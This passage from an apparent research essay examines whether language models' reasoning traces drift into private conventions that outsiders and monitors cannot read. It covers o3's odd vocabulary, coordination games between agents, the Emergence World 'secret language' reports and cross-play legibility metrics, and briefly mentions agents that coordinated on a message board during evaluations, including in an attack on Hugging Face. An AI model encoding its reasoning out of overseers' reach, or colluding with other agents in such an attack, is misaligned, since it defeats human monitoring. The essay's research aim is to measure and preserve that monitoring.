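| Inheritance | Same as in the older model | In models trained on the same older traces |

Undirected drift produces the vocabulary most like the private conventions of Cat and Dog, because the model settles on a word by chance when another would have worked equally well. Shorthand can also become private if the model chooses its abbreviations arbitrarily. Leftover habits produce the strangest-looking text, but that text may have no hidden meaning.

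The evidence is fairly clear that o3 does not use its odd words to conceal its reasoning. They were more frequent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, than in tests designed to tempt it into scheming, and o3 has no obvious reason to hide its reasoning about science.

1a3orn examined shorthand in the traces of DeepSeek V3.2, whose developers penalised long traces, on puzzles that asked for the order of events named after animals. As a trace went on, the model dropped verbs, left out the spaces after commas and abbreviated the names. The abbreviations did not save tokens, although the result looks like the start of a compressed language. "Dog" is one token for this model and "Dg" is two, while "Cat" and "Ct" are one each. A passage that 1a3orn checked took 92 tokens with the abbreviations and 89 with the words written out in full.

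People who take notes by hand or on a keyboard do save effort by writing "Dg", so the model probably picked up the habit from their notes. Similarly, in one trace, a model wrote the Chinese for "don't know either" with the wrong final character, which is pronounced *dào*, like the right one. People make this mistake when they type Chinese by sound. A language model doesn't type, so it must have learned the mistake from people who do. This kind of shorthand drifts away from polished prose towards another human style, and outsiders can read it.

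GPT-5's vocabulary resembles o3's, which suggests that GPT-5 inherited it. 1a3orn thinks that OpenAI used o3's traces to prepare the GPT-5 models, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. If that is right, the two models count as one observation of strange vocabulary. It would also mean that a convention could arise by chance in one training run and spread to a whole family of models. GPT-5 might then be able to understand o3's private terms even though no outsider could.

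Removing the odd words and measuring how much performance drops may give an ambiguous result. Jose suspects that the words are mostly leftovers that have become slightly useful, and expects performance to drop a little without them. But a model might also do worse because a trace without its usual filler is unfamiliar. The causes can also follow one another. A word that began as a mistake could later help the model change its approach, and then acquire a meaning.

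### Testing o3's filler words

The most famous examples of o3's language are poor evidence about the effects of outcome reward. Schoen and colleagues later released a few traces from o3 after its capabilities training and before its safety training. "Myself" and "Redwood" were already common in them, but strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far rarer than in the finished model. Schoen had not expected it, but most of the repetition seems to have come from safety training, in which OpenAI fine-tuned the model on example traces.

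This fits Sullivan and Koller's caution that a particular SFT run can drift more than an RLVR run. In o3, outcome reward came before the shifts in "scoreboard" and "Redwood", so it may be one of their causes. It is unlikely to be the main cause of the repeated filler, unless it started a habit that the later fine-tuning amplified. However, the sample of released traces is small, and OpenAI chose which to publish.

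In one informal test, a forum user asked o3 to design a sudoku and scattered some of the model's own odd words through the request, including "disclaim", "marinade", "illusions" and "overshadow". The visible reasoning didn't mention them. When the user replaced them with words like "glitch", "quantum" and "buffer", o3 commented on the nonsense and treated it as a stylistic choice. The user guessed that o3's odd words work like padding, with no meaning of their own, and nudge the model's internal state in some simple direction.

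Another forum user tried to repeat this and was not convinced. With the same "glitch" prompt, o3 referred only once, briefly, to the extra words. A glitch is also a more plausible theme for a sudoku than a disclaimer. When the second user put in near-synonyms of the odd words, such as "renounce", "sauce" and "visions", o3 again mentioned them only in passing. Training data contains plenty of stray text, which models usually do best to ignore. OpenAI also shows users only a summary of o3's reasoning, so the full trace may have mentioned words that the summary left out. A single run of each prompt isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

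Nostalgebraist asked o3 to think about a string of its own words until it worked out what they meant. The model looked for acronyms, counted letters and tried shifting the alphabet, as in a simple cipher. Partway through, it repeated the string fourteen times in a row, added "(lol)" and went back to looking for a cipher, without ever mentioning that it had just written in the style it was trying to explain.

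Schoen argues that o3 treats a user's message and its own reasoning as separate channels, so its puzzlement about the words in a user's message tells us little about whether it can use them in its reasoning. Similarly, few English speakers can explain when to say "the", though they use it correctly. A better test would alter some of the words in o3's own reasoning and let the model continue to an answer. This would provide the missing self-play measurement for o3, but only OpenAI can run the test, because outsiders can't edit o3's traces.

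### Whether drift is the default

Schoen argues that the words in reasoning traces lose their ordinary meanings under outcome reward unless developers prevent it. R1-Zero mixed languages, o3's words came to refer to different things before any safety training, Meta's coding model learned some gibberish, and GPT-5.3-Codex put foreign words into English sentences. On this view, when a company's models reason in tidy, friendly English, we should suspect that something in training favored that style. Anthropic's Claude models are the usual example, and Anthropic has disclosed that its rewards acted on the traces of several of them. R1's traces are also readable, because DeepSeek trained the model to make them so.

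Schoen compares the vocabulary to the personal shorthand in someone's hurried phone notes, which has changed over the years until nobody else can read it. Schoen does not predict an alien language, and agrees that o3's loops are probably useless and that easy remedies may exist.

Nostalgebraist and 1a3orn reply that o3 is the outlier. Nostalgebraist lists Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and several other model families whose traces are much closer to ordinary English. Some of these models are more capable than o3, and some probably had more reinforcement learning. If o3's style were what happens when nobody intervenes, R1-Zero should have been at least as strange, but in nostalgebraist's experience it is far more readable. Nostalgebraist doesn't claim that models stay readable by default. Outcome reward may leave the style open, so that it depends on details of the training and above all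 on where the model starts. A model that begins with clear traces could then keep them without further pressure. Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning tends to keep a model near its starting point gives this some support.

1a3orn adds that evidence for truly unfamiliar language comes from only two independent sources, Jose's paper and OpenAI's family of models, and that Jose's results did not reappear in hundreds of traces from other open models. 1a3orn thinks "watchers" is just jargon, a word used in a slightly specialised sense, and that bored nine-year-olds can invent far stranger language in five minutes.

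Nostalgebraist's sharpest objection is that no observation of a finished model could count against Schoen's view. An unreadable model counts as evidence for it, but a readable one doesn't count against it, because the developer may have secretly applied training pressure to its traces. The one intervention on o3's traces that we know something about, the fine-tuning during safety training, made them harder to read, so we can't assume that hidden pressure explains the readable models. Schoen answers that this conflates imitating example traces during safety training with rewarding pleasant reasoning, which can have opposite effects.

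I think nostalgebraist is right that the readable models can't be dismissed this way, and Schoen is right that they can't be counted as evidence against drift while their training remains secret. Nostalgebraist and 1a3orn judge how strange a trace looks, and by that standard o3 does stand alone. Schoen worries mainly about normal-looking words whose meanings have changed, which OpenAI's own researchers found only after a long manual search. Reading a hundred of Qwen's traces and finding nothing odd is good evidence that Qwen doesn't write like o3, but much weaker evidence that no familiar word in them has changed its meaning.

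To resolve the dispute, researchers would need to train a large model twice from the same starting point, once on outcomes alone and once with some pressure on the trace, and leave the intermediate checkpoints open to inspection. Repeating the experiment from a cleaner starting point would test nostalgebraist's explanation. The closest public experiments are Sullivan and Koller's small runs from several seeds, which suggest modest drift that depends on the model.

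### A habit with a known cause

OpenAI did find out why its models, starting with GPT-5.1, so often compared things to goblins and gremlins. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that after the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated.

The first clue was that mentions of goblins were concentrated in answers from "Nerdy", a personality ChatGPT users could choose, which instructed the model to be playful and undercut pretension. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times as many per answer as the rest. OpenAI then compared pairs of training outputs for the same task, with and without goblins or gremlins, and checked how each reward had scored them. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to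 encourage the Nerdy style tended to give a higher score to the version with a goblin or gremlin.

That reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions without them rose by nearly the same proportion, so the habit had spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded. OpenAI describes a loop that can make this worse. A reward favours a playful style, some playful answers contain a goblin, the model writes more goblins, and developers then use its answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. The company found many creatures in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5, whose training began before anyone found the cause, never had a Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did.

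ChatGPT's use of "goblin" is an example of drift, and it is partly arbitrary, since a slightly different reward might have led to another word, such as "pirate". It is not private, because any reader can tell that a "little goblin" in a program is a small, annoying fault, and the word appeared in the answers, where millions of people could complain about it. The reward that caused it also depended directly on style, so the case is weak evidence about what happens when only the correctness of the answer counts.

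It does make inheritance a more believable explanation for GPT-5's "illusions" and "overshadow", because here OpenAI could trace a verbal habit from one model's output into the next model's training data. It also shows how much access such an explanation requires. OpenAI had the rewards, the training outputs and the fine-tuning data, and was looking for a word everyone had noticed. It still took about five months from the first investigation to publish an answer. Nobody has published a comparable search of the rewards to explain o3's "scoreboard".

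## Conventions between language-model agents

Outsiders cannot edit o3's traces or inspect the rewards that shaped them, but anyone can test whether two language models understand each other in a game. Hayler and colleagues ran this test with nine small games, including Cat and Dog. The agents learn each game from a written description and their weights stay fixed, so any code they use to communicate must come from habits they already had or from reasoning during the game.

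Hayler and colleagues tested two kinds of agent. A text agent plays one role, and the researchers prompt it for every move. A code agent writes a program that plays both roles without further help from the model. Pairing Alice from one program with Bob from another gives a cross-play score, much as pairing agents from separate training runs does. The instructions explained this test and told the agents to aim for a high score with unfamiliar partners.

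Some of the games involve signals, and others involve deciding who goes first. In Narrow Tunnel, two agents have to swap ends of a tunnel whose middle has room for only one of them. The problem comes from a video of two Waymo cars that kept yielding to each other. In Brittle Bridge, the bridge collapses if both agents stay on it for more than one turn. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, playing as text agents with copies of themselves, often failed in seven of the nine games.

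### Two natural codes for one light

In one round of Cat and Dog, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other". It considered removing the wall for a certain 5 points, but tried for the 10. It matched "action" with the first option and used the light to mean "cat". GPT-5.2 reasoned that a light is an active warning, called "light on = dog" the natural convention, and guessed dog. The codes were incompatible, so the round failed.

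Both models wrote out their codes in plain English, so anyone who read the two traces side by side could have predicted the failure. But with "harbor" and "velvet", the arbitrary choice of words makes the trace unreadable.

Gemini used the same code every time, so it did well when paired with itself. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so the light gave Bob no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the right strategy for playing with strangers. They removed the wall when playing Alice and declined to guess from the light when playing Bob.

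Hayler and colleagues then told the agents that their partner was an identical copy. If a model always found the same code natural, it could now use the light and collect 10 points every time. GPT-5.2 had removed the wall in about 75% of games, but did so in only about 5% after being told. It acted as if it shared a code with its copy, but it turned on the light for both cats and dogs, so the light could not distinguish them. Identical weights are evidently not enough to produce a private convention without rewarded practice.

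### Codes that belong to a model

The code agents' scores in Cat and Dog separate one program's habits from those of the model that wrote it.

| Model | Own program | Another program by the same model | Programs by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
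| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |

The middle column is based on only three pairings per model, so I wouldn't read much into Claude's −7.50. Three matches out of three could also be luck, since this would happen one time in eight if each program picked its code at random. But Gemini also used the same code consistently as a text agent, so its habit is probably real. Testing Gemini only against itself would have shown no sign of a private convention.

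Many programs based their code on alphabetical order. They matched "cat" with "on" because "cat" comes before "dog" and they wrongly placed "on" before "off". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, and so matched "cat" with "off". Even when applied correctly, alphabetical order is a poor rule for agents with no prior contact, because they may have the same game in different languages, and in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

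Such habits can still raise scores. In the card game Tiny Hanabi Fixed, two opposite codes each earn 10 points and a safe move earns 8. Programs written by different models averaged 9.53, because nearly all of them matched action A with card 1 and action C with card 2. A method that ignored the names would have used the safe move and earned 8. In the original Tiny Hanabi, only the reverse matching earns 10 every time, and the average across models was 6.48, with some programs using the reverse matching and others following alphabetical order.

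More reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's average in Cat and Dog fell from 3.23 points at low effort to 0.86 at high effort, because more reasoning more often led it to rely on a convention it assumed its partner shared. High effort raised the use of the safe move from 0% to 74% for Claude Opus 5 and from 26% to 49% for Grok 4.5, but only from 6% to 11% for GPT-5.6 Sol, far below the rate for the older GPT-5.2.

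### Written principles for strangers

Developers who train agents separately can still agree on a training rule, which is the idea behind methods such as other-play. Hayler and colleagues apply this idea to prompts through a coordination-friendly definition, a short text that developers could all give to their agents. Under the handwritten version, an agent should avoid any move that depends on a signal that an equivalent signal could replace, or on a division of roles that the players could swap.

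In Cat and Dog, giving text agents the definition worked perfectly. Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 played five games in every combination, and each pairing averaged 5 points. Without the definition, the averages ranged from −1 to 7. Showing the agents examples of good coordination in other games was much less reliable. For code agents paired across models, the definition raised the average from −0.51 to 4.46.

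The definition causes trouble in games where a convention would be useful. In a ten-round game built like Cat and Dog, agents can reveal the answer early and agree on a code for the remaining rounds. Without the definition, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With it, both made the safe move every time and scored 50. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, where the alphabet had worked well for the programs, the definition lowered the average across models from 9.53 to 7.10. At the bridge, text agents sometimes got stuck because each waited for the other to step on first.

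The definition reduced the text agents' failure rate in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. Hayler and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 propose and revise definitions. The best one is an instruction to prefer moves that are reasonable under several interpretations their partner might have. It is about a third as long as the handwritten definition and worked better for Grok 4.1 Fast.

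### Why coding agents did better

Shashank Chirra, joint first author of that study, also led *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), which seems to find the opposite. As in the earlier study, the agents write programs and their weights stay fixed. The earlier code agents had a single attempt, but these can run a program, look at its score and rewrite it many times. The scores come only from self-play, though the agents are told that the goal is to coordinate with independent partners.

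Chirra and colleagues used larger games on which earlier methods had failed. Overcooked V2 is a cooking game, and some of its kitchens require players to work out a convention during play. Yokai is a cooperative card game that depends on memory. Each cell in the table gives the score with a program's or agent's own partner, then the score with a partner from another run.

| Game | Ordinary self-play training | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
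|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked V2, simple demonstration kitchen | 172 / 36 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
| Overcooked V2, simple kitchen for grounded coordination | 154 / −55 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Overcooked V2, simple kitchen for conventions formed in play | 145 / −81 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
| Yokai, nine cards, perfect memory | 7.5 / 1.6 | 7.5 / 7.3 | 7.0 / 7.0 |

In the second kitchen, the programs scored lower with their own partners than self-play agents did, but their scores barely fell with a new partner. The wall in Cat and Dog involves the same tradeoff. In a wider kitchen that requires conventions formed in play, however, programs by Claude Opus 5 still dropped from 209 with their own partners to 120 with new ones.

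The two studies used different models, tools and games, so their results don't contradict each other. Newer models are part of the explanation, since Chirra and colleagues found that more capable models wrote better programs. They can't explain all of it, because GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever made the safe move as a text agent in Cat and Dog, yet its programs coordinated well across runs in Overcooked V2. Being able to revise a program probably helps, although self-play scores alone can't expose an arbitrary code. The larger games also give partners many turns to adapt to each other, while a wrong guess about the animal ends Cat and Dog.

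Running the newer coding agents on Cat and Dog would take an afternoon and answer much of this. It is also unclear how much of the agreement is specific to one model, as with Gemini's light code. The scores in the table come from pairs of programs written by the same model, though Chirra and colleagues report that the compatibility extends to other model families. Memorised solutions seem an unlikely explanation, because GPT-6 Astra could not correctly name any of the six Overcooked V2 kitchens.

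The same study includes a case where a shared code is desirable. Hanabi players often agree beforehand on a published set of conventions. When Chirra and colleagues gave coding agents the text of one such set, the resulting programs played better with a bot that follows those conventions than earlier methods did. Vaduguru and colleagues (2026) have also studied models that form conventions people can understand, in games where one player describes an image and the other picks it out. A convention saves many words and does no harm if everyone who needs to read it knows it.

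### The "secret language" of September 2026

In September 2026, news outlets reported that chatbots had developed their own language. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) reported that up to half of the messages were unintelligible. The reports drew on a preprint about the second season of Emergence World, a simulation run by the New York company Emergence.

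The blog post *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (SmarterArticles, 2026) gives the fullest account of the set-up. Eighty agents spent 16 days in eight simulated worlds. Seven worlds each ran on a single model, and the eighth used a mix of them. The agents had memories, jobs, money and reputations. Nothing in the accounts suggests that Emergence trained the models' weights, so the new vocabulary must have been stored in the agents' memories and messages.

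Andrea Baronchelli, who has studied for two decades how groups settle on shared words, notes in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2026) that Emergence neither instructed the agents to invent expressions nor rewarded them for it. The economy may still have influenced which expressions they used, because agents with a reputation to lose have reason to talk about trust. Mistral agents, for instance, used "the ledger remembers" more than 5,000 times to warn each other that past behaviour counts, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026).

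Human reviewers who had not lived in the agents' world judged which messages they could follow. In the first days, they were reportedly unable to understand up to about 55% of messages by Gemini agents, 50% by OpenAI agents, over 40% by Claude agents and 20% by DeepSeek agents. Messages by Qwen and Mistral agents stayed mostly readable. One Claude agent wrote of "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". A reader would need to know that "cold hands" are independent reviewers to see that the phrase describes a document that survived three reviews.

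The language drifted, but much of it was slang that an outsider could learn. It is harder to say whether it was arbitrary. Baronchelli notes that each world ran only once and most worlds used a single model, so nobody can tell whether two worlds differed by chance or because their models differed. SmarterArticles adds that Emergence had not yet released the full transcripts, which outsiders would need to check the claims about language.

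*AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (December 2026), a larger study that Baronchelli co-wrote, supplies some of the missing evidence. It tracks new names through more than 2.5 million messages from simulated towns, grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names, but few caught on, and shorter ones did better in the towns and on the social network. In follow-up experiments, agents had to name objects with no distinguishing features, and separate populations settled on different names. These names were therefore arbitrary by Lewis's definition, and forming them did not require reward training.

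A single model's preferences do not always predict the winning name. *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, from City St George's, describes an earlier experiment in which groups of 24 to 200 agents played a naming game in pairs and arrived at shared conventions. Baronchelli, who took part in that work, reports that a group could develop a bias that none of its members had alone.

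Conventions can matter even when they are easy to understand. Baronchelli also recounts an investigation by METR and Redwood Research into agents that found a shared message board during OpenAI evaluations. The agents used words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "owner" to coordinate their work, which included an attack on the company Hugging Face. Anyone could read these words, and they made the group better organised, whatever it was doing.

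### Codes under a character limit

Unlike Emergence World, *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) limits how many characters its agents can use to communicate. One agent sees the symptoms of an imaginary alien, and the other has the list of treatments, which changes every round. They have to treat the alien before they run out of characters. Between some rounds, they can discuss what went wrong and improve their language, and these discussions don't count toward the limit.

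The researchers conducted 120 runs of 15 rounds each with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. With a budget of 2,000 characters, the agents kept to English. With 150 characters and a chance to talk between rounds, they often built compact codes with regular parts that they could combine into new messages. Without the discussions, they developed no new language. Weaker models such as Llama-3.3-70B did not develop one under any conditions.

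Stengel-Eskin and colleagues call the codes incomprehensible to humans, but they report the change as a rise in perplexity, from about 320 to 1,700. Perplexity here measures how poorly GPT-2, an old language model, predicts the text. The rise is strong evidence that the text drifted, but only weak evidence that people can't understand it, since GPT-2 would also predict notes like "12, 4, 16" poorly. The shortening itself was predictable, as it is with length penalties on traces.

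In a further test, the researchers replaced one agent with a newcomer that had seen earlier messages and the actions that followed, but not the discussions in which the agents defined their terms. The newcomer still learned the language. Even models too weak to invent such a language could learn one, and they asked about terms whose meaning they couldn't work out from the parts. A monitor with the same history might do as well, and one that could also read the discussions would have the agents' own definitions to work from.

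### From messages to traces

Facebook's negotiating agents, which drew similar headlines in 2017, are in one way a closer match for reasoning traces than anything in Emergence World. SmarterArticles recounts that training updated those agents while they talked, and that their English decayed into repetition because no reward depended on grammar. In the new experiments by Hayler, Chirra and Stengel-Eskin and their colleagues, no reward changes the weights. Their agents draw on what they learned from human text, and *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) warns that this prior can dominate behaviour so strongly that apparent inventions may be inherited.

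They do show that a model can coin a term and keep using it consistently within one long text, without any training on the term. A reasoning trace of forty thousand words is long enough for this to happen. A reader who starts at the beginning can usually follow, as the newcomer did, but a monitor that sees only an excerpt may be as confused as Emergence's reviewers were. The term is lost when the task ends unless something stores it.

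Reinforcement learning could store a convention in a model's weights. After enough training, a model may use a handy abbreviation without first defining it, so that the definition exists only in the weights. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' game would be a good way to test for this. Researchers could train the agents on their successful rounds, delete the history, and check whether the agents still understand each other and whether agents from another run understand them.

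## Measuring whether an outsider can read a trace

A cross-play test for reasoning traces needs writers and readers. Each model writes traces for the same set of questions, and then every model, including the writer, tries to answer those questions with the help of each trace. Let $A_{ij}$ be the accuracy of reader $j$ with traces by writer $i$, and $B_j$ the accuracy of reader $j$ with no trace at all. The reader's gain is

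$$G_{ij} = A_{ij} - B_j$$

The gains go in a table with one row per writer and one column per reader. If each model has a private convention, the gains are high on the diagonal, where models read their own traces, and low everywhere else. Here is an invented example with two sibling runs, A and B.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| No trace | 30% | 30% |
| Traces by A | 80% (+50) | 40% (+10) |
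| Traces by B | 40% (+10) | 80% (+50) |

To get a single number, take the average of the diagonal gains and subtract the average of the others:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}(G_{AA} + G_{BB} - G_{AB} - G_{BA})$$

Here $D$ is 40 points. The formula adds each reader's accuracy without a trace once and subtracts it once, so it cancels, and $D$ equals the gap between self-play and cross-play scores. The separate gains are still useful, because if a model gains nothing even from its own traces, they contain no code that helps it.

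### Two ways to misread the table

Suppose instead that A is a much stronger model than B and both write plain English. A leaves out steps that are easy for it. A third model, C, is as strong as A but comes from another company.

| | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Traces by A | 90% (+50) | 25% (+5) | 88% (+48) |
| Traces by B | 65% (+25) | 45% (+25) | 65% (+25) |

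C has never trained with A, yet it follows A's traces almost as well as A does. The $D$ of 22.5 points calculated from A and B alone therefore reflects B's inability to fill in the missing steps, rather than a moderately private code. A fair test needs readers about as capable as the writer, which is why sibling runs are useful.

A trace that states its answer causes the opposite mistake. If the two siblings with private codes each end their traces with "so the answer is 16", any reader can copy the 16. All four accuracies then rise to nearly 100% and $D$ falls to about zero, although neither model can read the other's working. Researchers can cut the trace before the answer appears, but if they cut it too early, the reader has to solve the problem alone.

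Very weak readers can fail even to copy the answer from a trace. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) describes an experiment that gave one model's traces to another on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Some readers gave a wrong answer even though the trace stated the right one.

### Twelve writers and two weak readers

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) reports the most measurements of this kind so far. The researchers collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on MATH, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. They used only traces that had led to the right answer. They gave two much weaker models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, each question with progressively longer portions of the trace, and let them continue the reasoning before answering. Each trace-writing model's score is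 the weaker models' average accuracy across all the portions.

The most accurate writer, GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh out of 12, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, the most accurate writers after the two GPT-OSS models, came first and third. Roytburg and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the highest-performing models rank lowest. Across all models and tasks, the correlation between accuracy and score was only −0.39. Trace length predicted score better, with a correlation of +0.68, perhaps because long traces leave fewer steps for the reader to fill in.

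Another reason Kimi ranked first is that some of its excerpts already contained the answer. When the researchers dropped all such excerpts, Kimi fell from first to sixth on MATH and from second to ninth on the science questions. GPT-OSS-120B came last on both.

Roytburg and colleagues then tried stronger readers on some of the problems. Llama-3.3-70B scored much higher than Phi-3-Mini with every kind of trace, but its scores put the 12 writers in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.92 on MATH). Traces that are relatively hard for small readers are evidently relatively hard for a large one too. This could be because the traces are terse notes with missing steps or because they use a private code. Having GPT-OSS-120B continue its own shortened traces would help distinguish the two.

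One of their checks comes close to measuring $D$ for whole families of models. Four of the 12 writers are built on Qwen models. Replacing Phi-3-Mini with a Qwen model as the reader raised MATH scores by an average of 33 points for those four writers and 24 points for the other eight. On the science questions, the increases were 17 and 13 points. The Qwen reader's advantage with Qwen traces was therefore about 9 points on MATH and 4 points on the science questions. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that these traces are easier for the reader to continue because they resemble what it would have written.

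Continuing a trace is also a different ability from checking it. When the researchers asked weak models whether a trace contained a mistake, Phi-3-Mini did better on MATH when the trace came from a model that had scored well in the reading test. On the science questions, this relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. The weak models were right only 51% to 57% of the time on those questions, compared with 50% for guessing, probably because they didn't know enough science.

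### Copying the answer or using the reasoning

In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate copying from reading. They had three stronger models write traces for four weaker models to read. They cut each trace into ten parts and showed the weaker models one more part at a time. The weaker models had to answer immediately in one condition and could reason further first in the other.

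On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition with whole-number answers, readers with complete traces came within 0.17 percentage points of the writers' own accuracy on average. But when the readers had to answer at once, 94.5% of their first correct answers came in or after the part of the trace that stated the answer. High reader accuracy on complete traces therefore doesn't establish that the traces are legible, since even a trace made of "harbor" and "velvet" would pass this test if it ended in the right number.

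When the readers could continue reasoning, 88.11% of their first correct answers came before the trace revealed the answer. Some of these are unsurprising, since one reader, SmolLM3, could solve 40% of the problems without help. Cheng and colleagues therefore picked out 494 cases in which the reader failed without a trace but succeeded with an excerpt that didn't contain the answer. In 235 of them the excerpt mainly supplied an approach, such as a useful equation. In 234 it supplied intermediate results, and the remaining 25 were mixed or unclear. Some of the 494 successes may be luck, since readers had ten excerpts per trace and so several chances to succeed. Still, this is the best evidence in any of these studies that models can use the content of each other's unfinished reasoning.

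The other two tasks show why the "no trace" column matters. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, readers already knew many of the answers, so 64.4% of first correct answers under the answer-at-once rule came before the trace revealed the answer. In logic puzzles with many blanks to fill in, readers first succeeded when the trace had stated, on average, 83% of the solution if they had to answer at once and 38% if they could keep reasoning.

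### An apparent failure between families

In *Reasoning Relay*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that Llama-3.1-70B solved 60.80% of 5,000 MATH problems. When they cut off its traces early and had the much smaller Gemma-3-1B finish them, accuracy fell to 36.16%. This looks like a failure of one model family to continue another's reasoning, and they attribute it to differences in reasoning style between the families.

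Gemma-3-1B solves 36.28% of the problems by itself, however. The start of Llama's trace made no difference to it, and the fall from 60.80% mostly reflects the difference between a model with 70 billion parameters and one with a billion. The published figures are enough to work out the gains for both writers and both readers. These are for the latest of the three cuts, in percentage points:

| | Reader Gemma-3-1B | Reader Llama-3.1-8B |
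|---|---|---|
| Traces by Gemma-3-4B | +19.0 | +16.0 |
| Traces by Llama-3.1-70B | +5.7 | +2.3 |

Both readers gained far more from Gemma's traces. Llama-3.1-8B did worse with traces from its own larger relative, even though that model is about as good at the task as Gemma-3-4B. With the two families as A and B, $D$ is −0.2 points here and about +2 points at the two earlier cuts. There is hardly any family advantage, and the clearer result is that both readers did poorly with the Llama traces.

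The largest complete table comes from *CoT-X* (2025), which tests every pairing of four DeepSeek-R1 models and four Qwen3 models on 7,501 questions from Japanese medical licensing exams. Pairs from the same family did best, and DeepSeek traces worked better for Qwen readers than Qwen traces did for DeepSeek readers. This asymmetry may have little to do with how well the models read each other's traces, because Qwen3-8B beat DeepSeek-R1-7B by more than 40 percentage points when each worked alone, so Qwen readers would score higher with almost any trace.

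*CoT-X* has a more serious problem as a test for private codes, because in its main condition Qwen3-32B condensed each trace and rewrote it as a coherent summary before any reader saw it. If a trace contained a word like "harbor", the summary may have translated, dropped or garbled it. The comparison condition kept the original wording but only the first part of each trace. At 64 tokens, its average accuracy was 37%, against 52% for the summaries. Rewriting helped most when the trace and the reader came from different model families, and when the reader was small. This could mean that rewriting removed differences in style, but the truncated traces had also lost their conclusions. The two families aren't fully separate either, since Roytburg and colleagues class DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model as built on Qwen.

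These four studies show differences in style and ability rather than private codes. Most of the low scores have ordinary explanations, such as missing steps or a reader that can't do the mathematics. The advantages within model families are small, and models in a family share so much training that common habits are unsurprising. None of the four studies compares sibling runs. Sullivan and Koller did, but they had no comparable self-play score.

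### Finding the convention itself

Even a perfect table would only show that a private convention exists somewhere in the traces. To find individual conventions in Hanabi, Fukushima and Puphal use a measure introduced in *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026).

Suppose a player is about to play a card. The hints so far and the cards in view leave eight equally likely possibilities, and three of them would fit. Someone who takes the hints literally will fail five times out of eight, or 62.5% of the time. If experienced players in this position fail only 10% of the time, they must be getting information from somewhere else. The convention gap is the average of this difference over $N$ plays:

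$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)$$

Here $\hat{p}_i$ is the calculated chance that play $i$ fails, and $y_i$ is 1 if it did fail and 0 if it didn't.

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap goes to zero over many games under three conditions: the shuffle is fair, players use only what they have seen and heard in the game, and a partner's choice of hint reveals nothing beyond its literal content. If the first two hold and the gap isn't zero, the choice of hint must have carried extra information. That information need not come from a convention, because a partner who prefers to point at playable cards also creates a gap. A gap of zero doesn't rule out a convention, because an agent that plays only cards it is sure of will have no gap, whatever its partner's hints mean.

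Fukushima and Puphal break the gap down by situation. They describe each play by six features: what the partner just did, how the hint related to the cards on the table, which hints the card had received, how long ago the last hint was, where the card sat in the hand, and how many hint tokens remained. They use half of the games to define categories. Each combination of features that occurs often enough becomes a category, and the algorithm merges rarer combinations by dropping features in a fixed order. They then take their measurements from the other half, so that chance patterns in the games used to define the categories don't bias the results.

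They applied this to 425 games between people and to five levels of agents trained by off-belief learning. Level 1 learns to take hints literally, and each higher level learns to interpret the one below. The gap was 1.6 percentage points at level 1, 21.7 at level 5 and 26.2 for people. The gap doesn't measure skill, since people had a larger gap than level 5 but averaged 18.52 points per game to level 5's 24.16.

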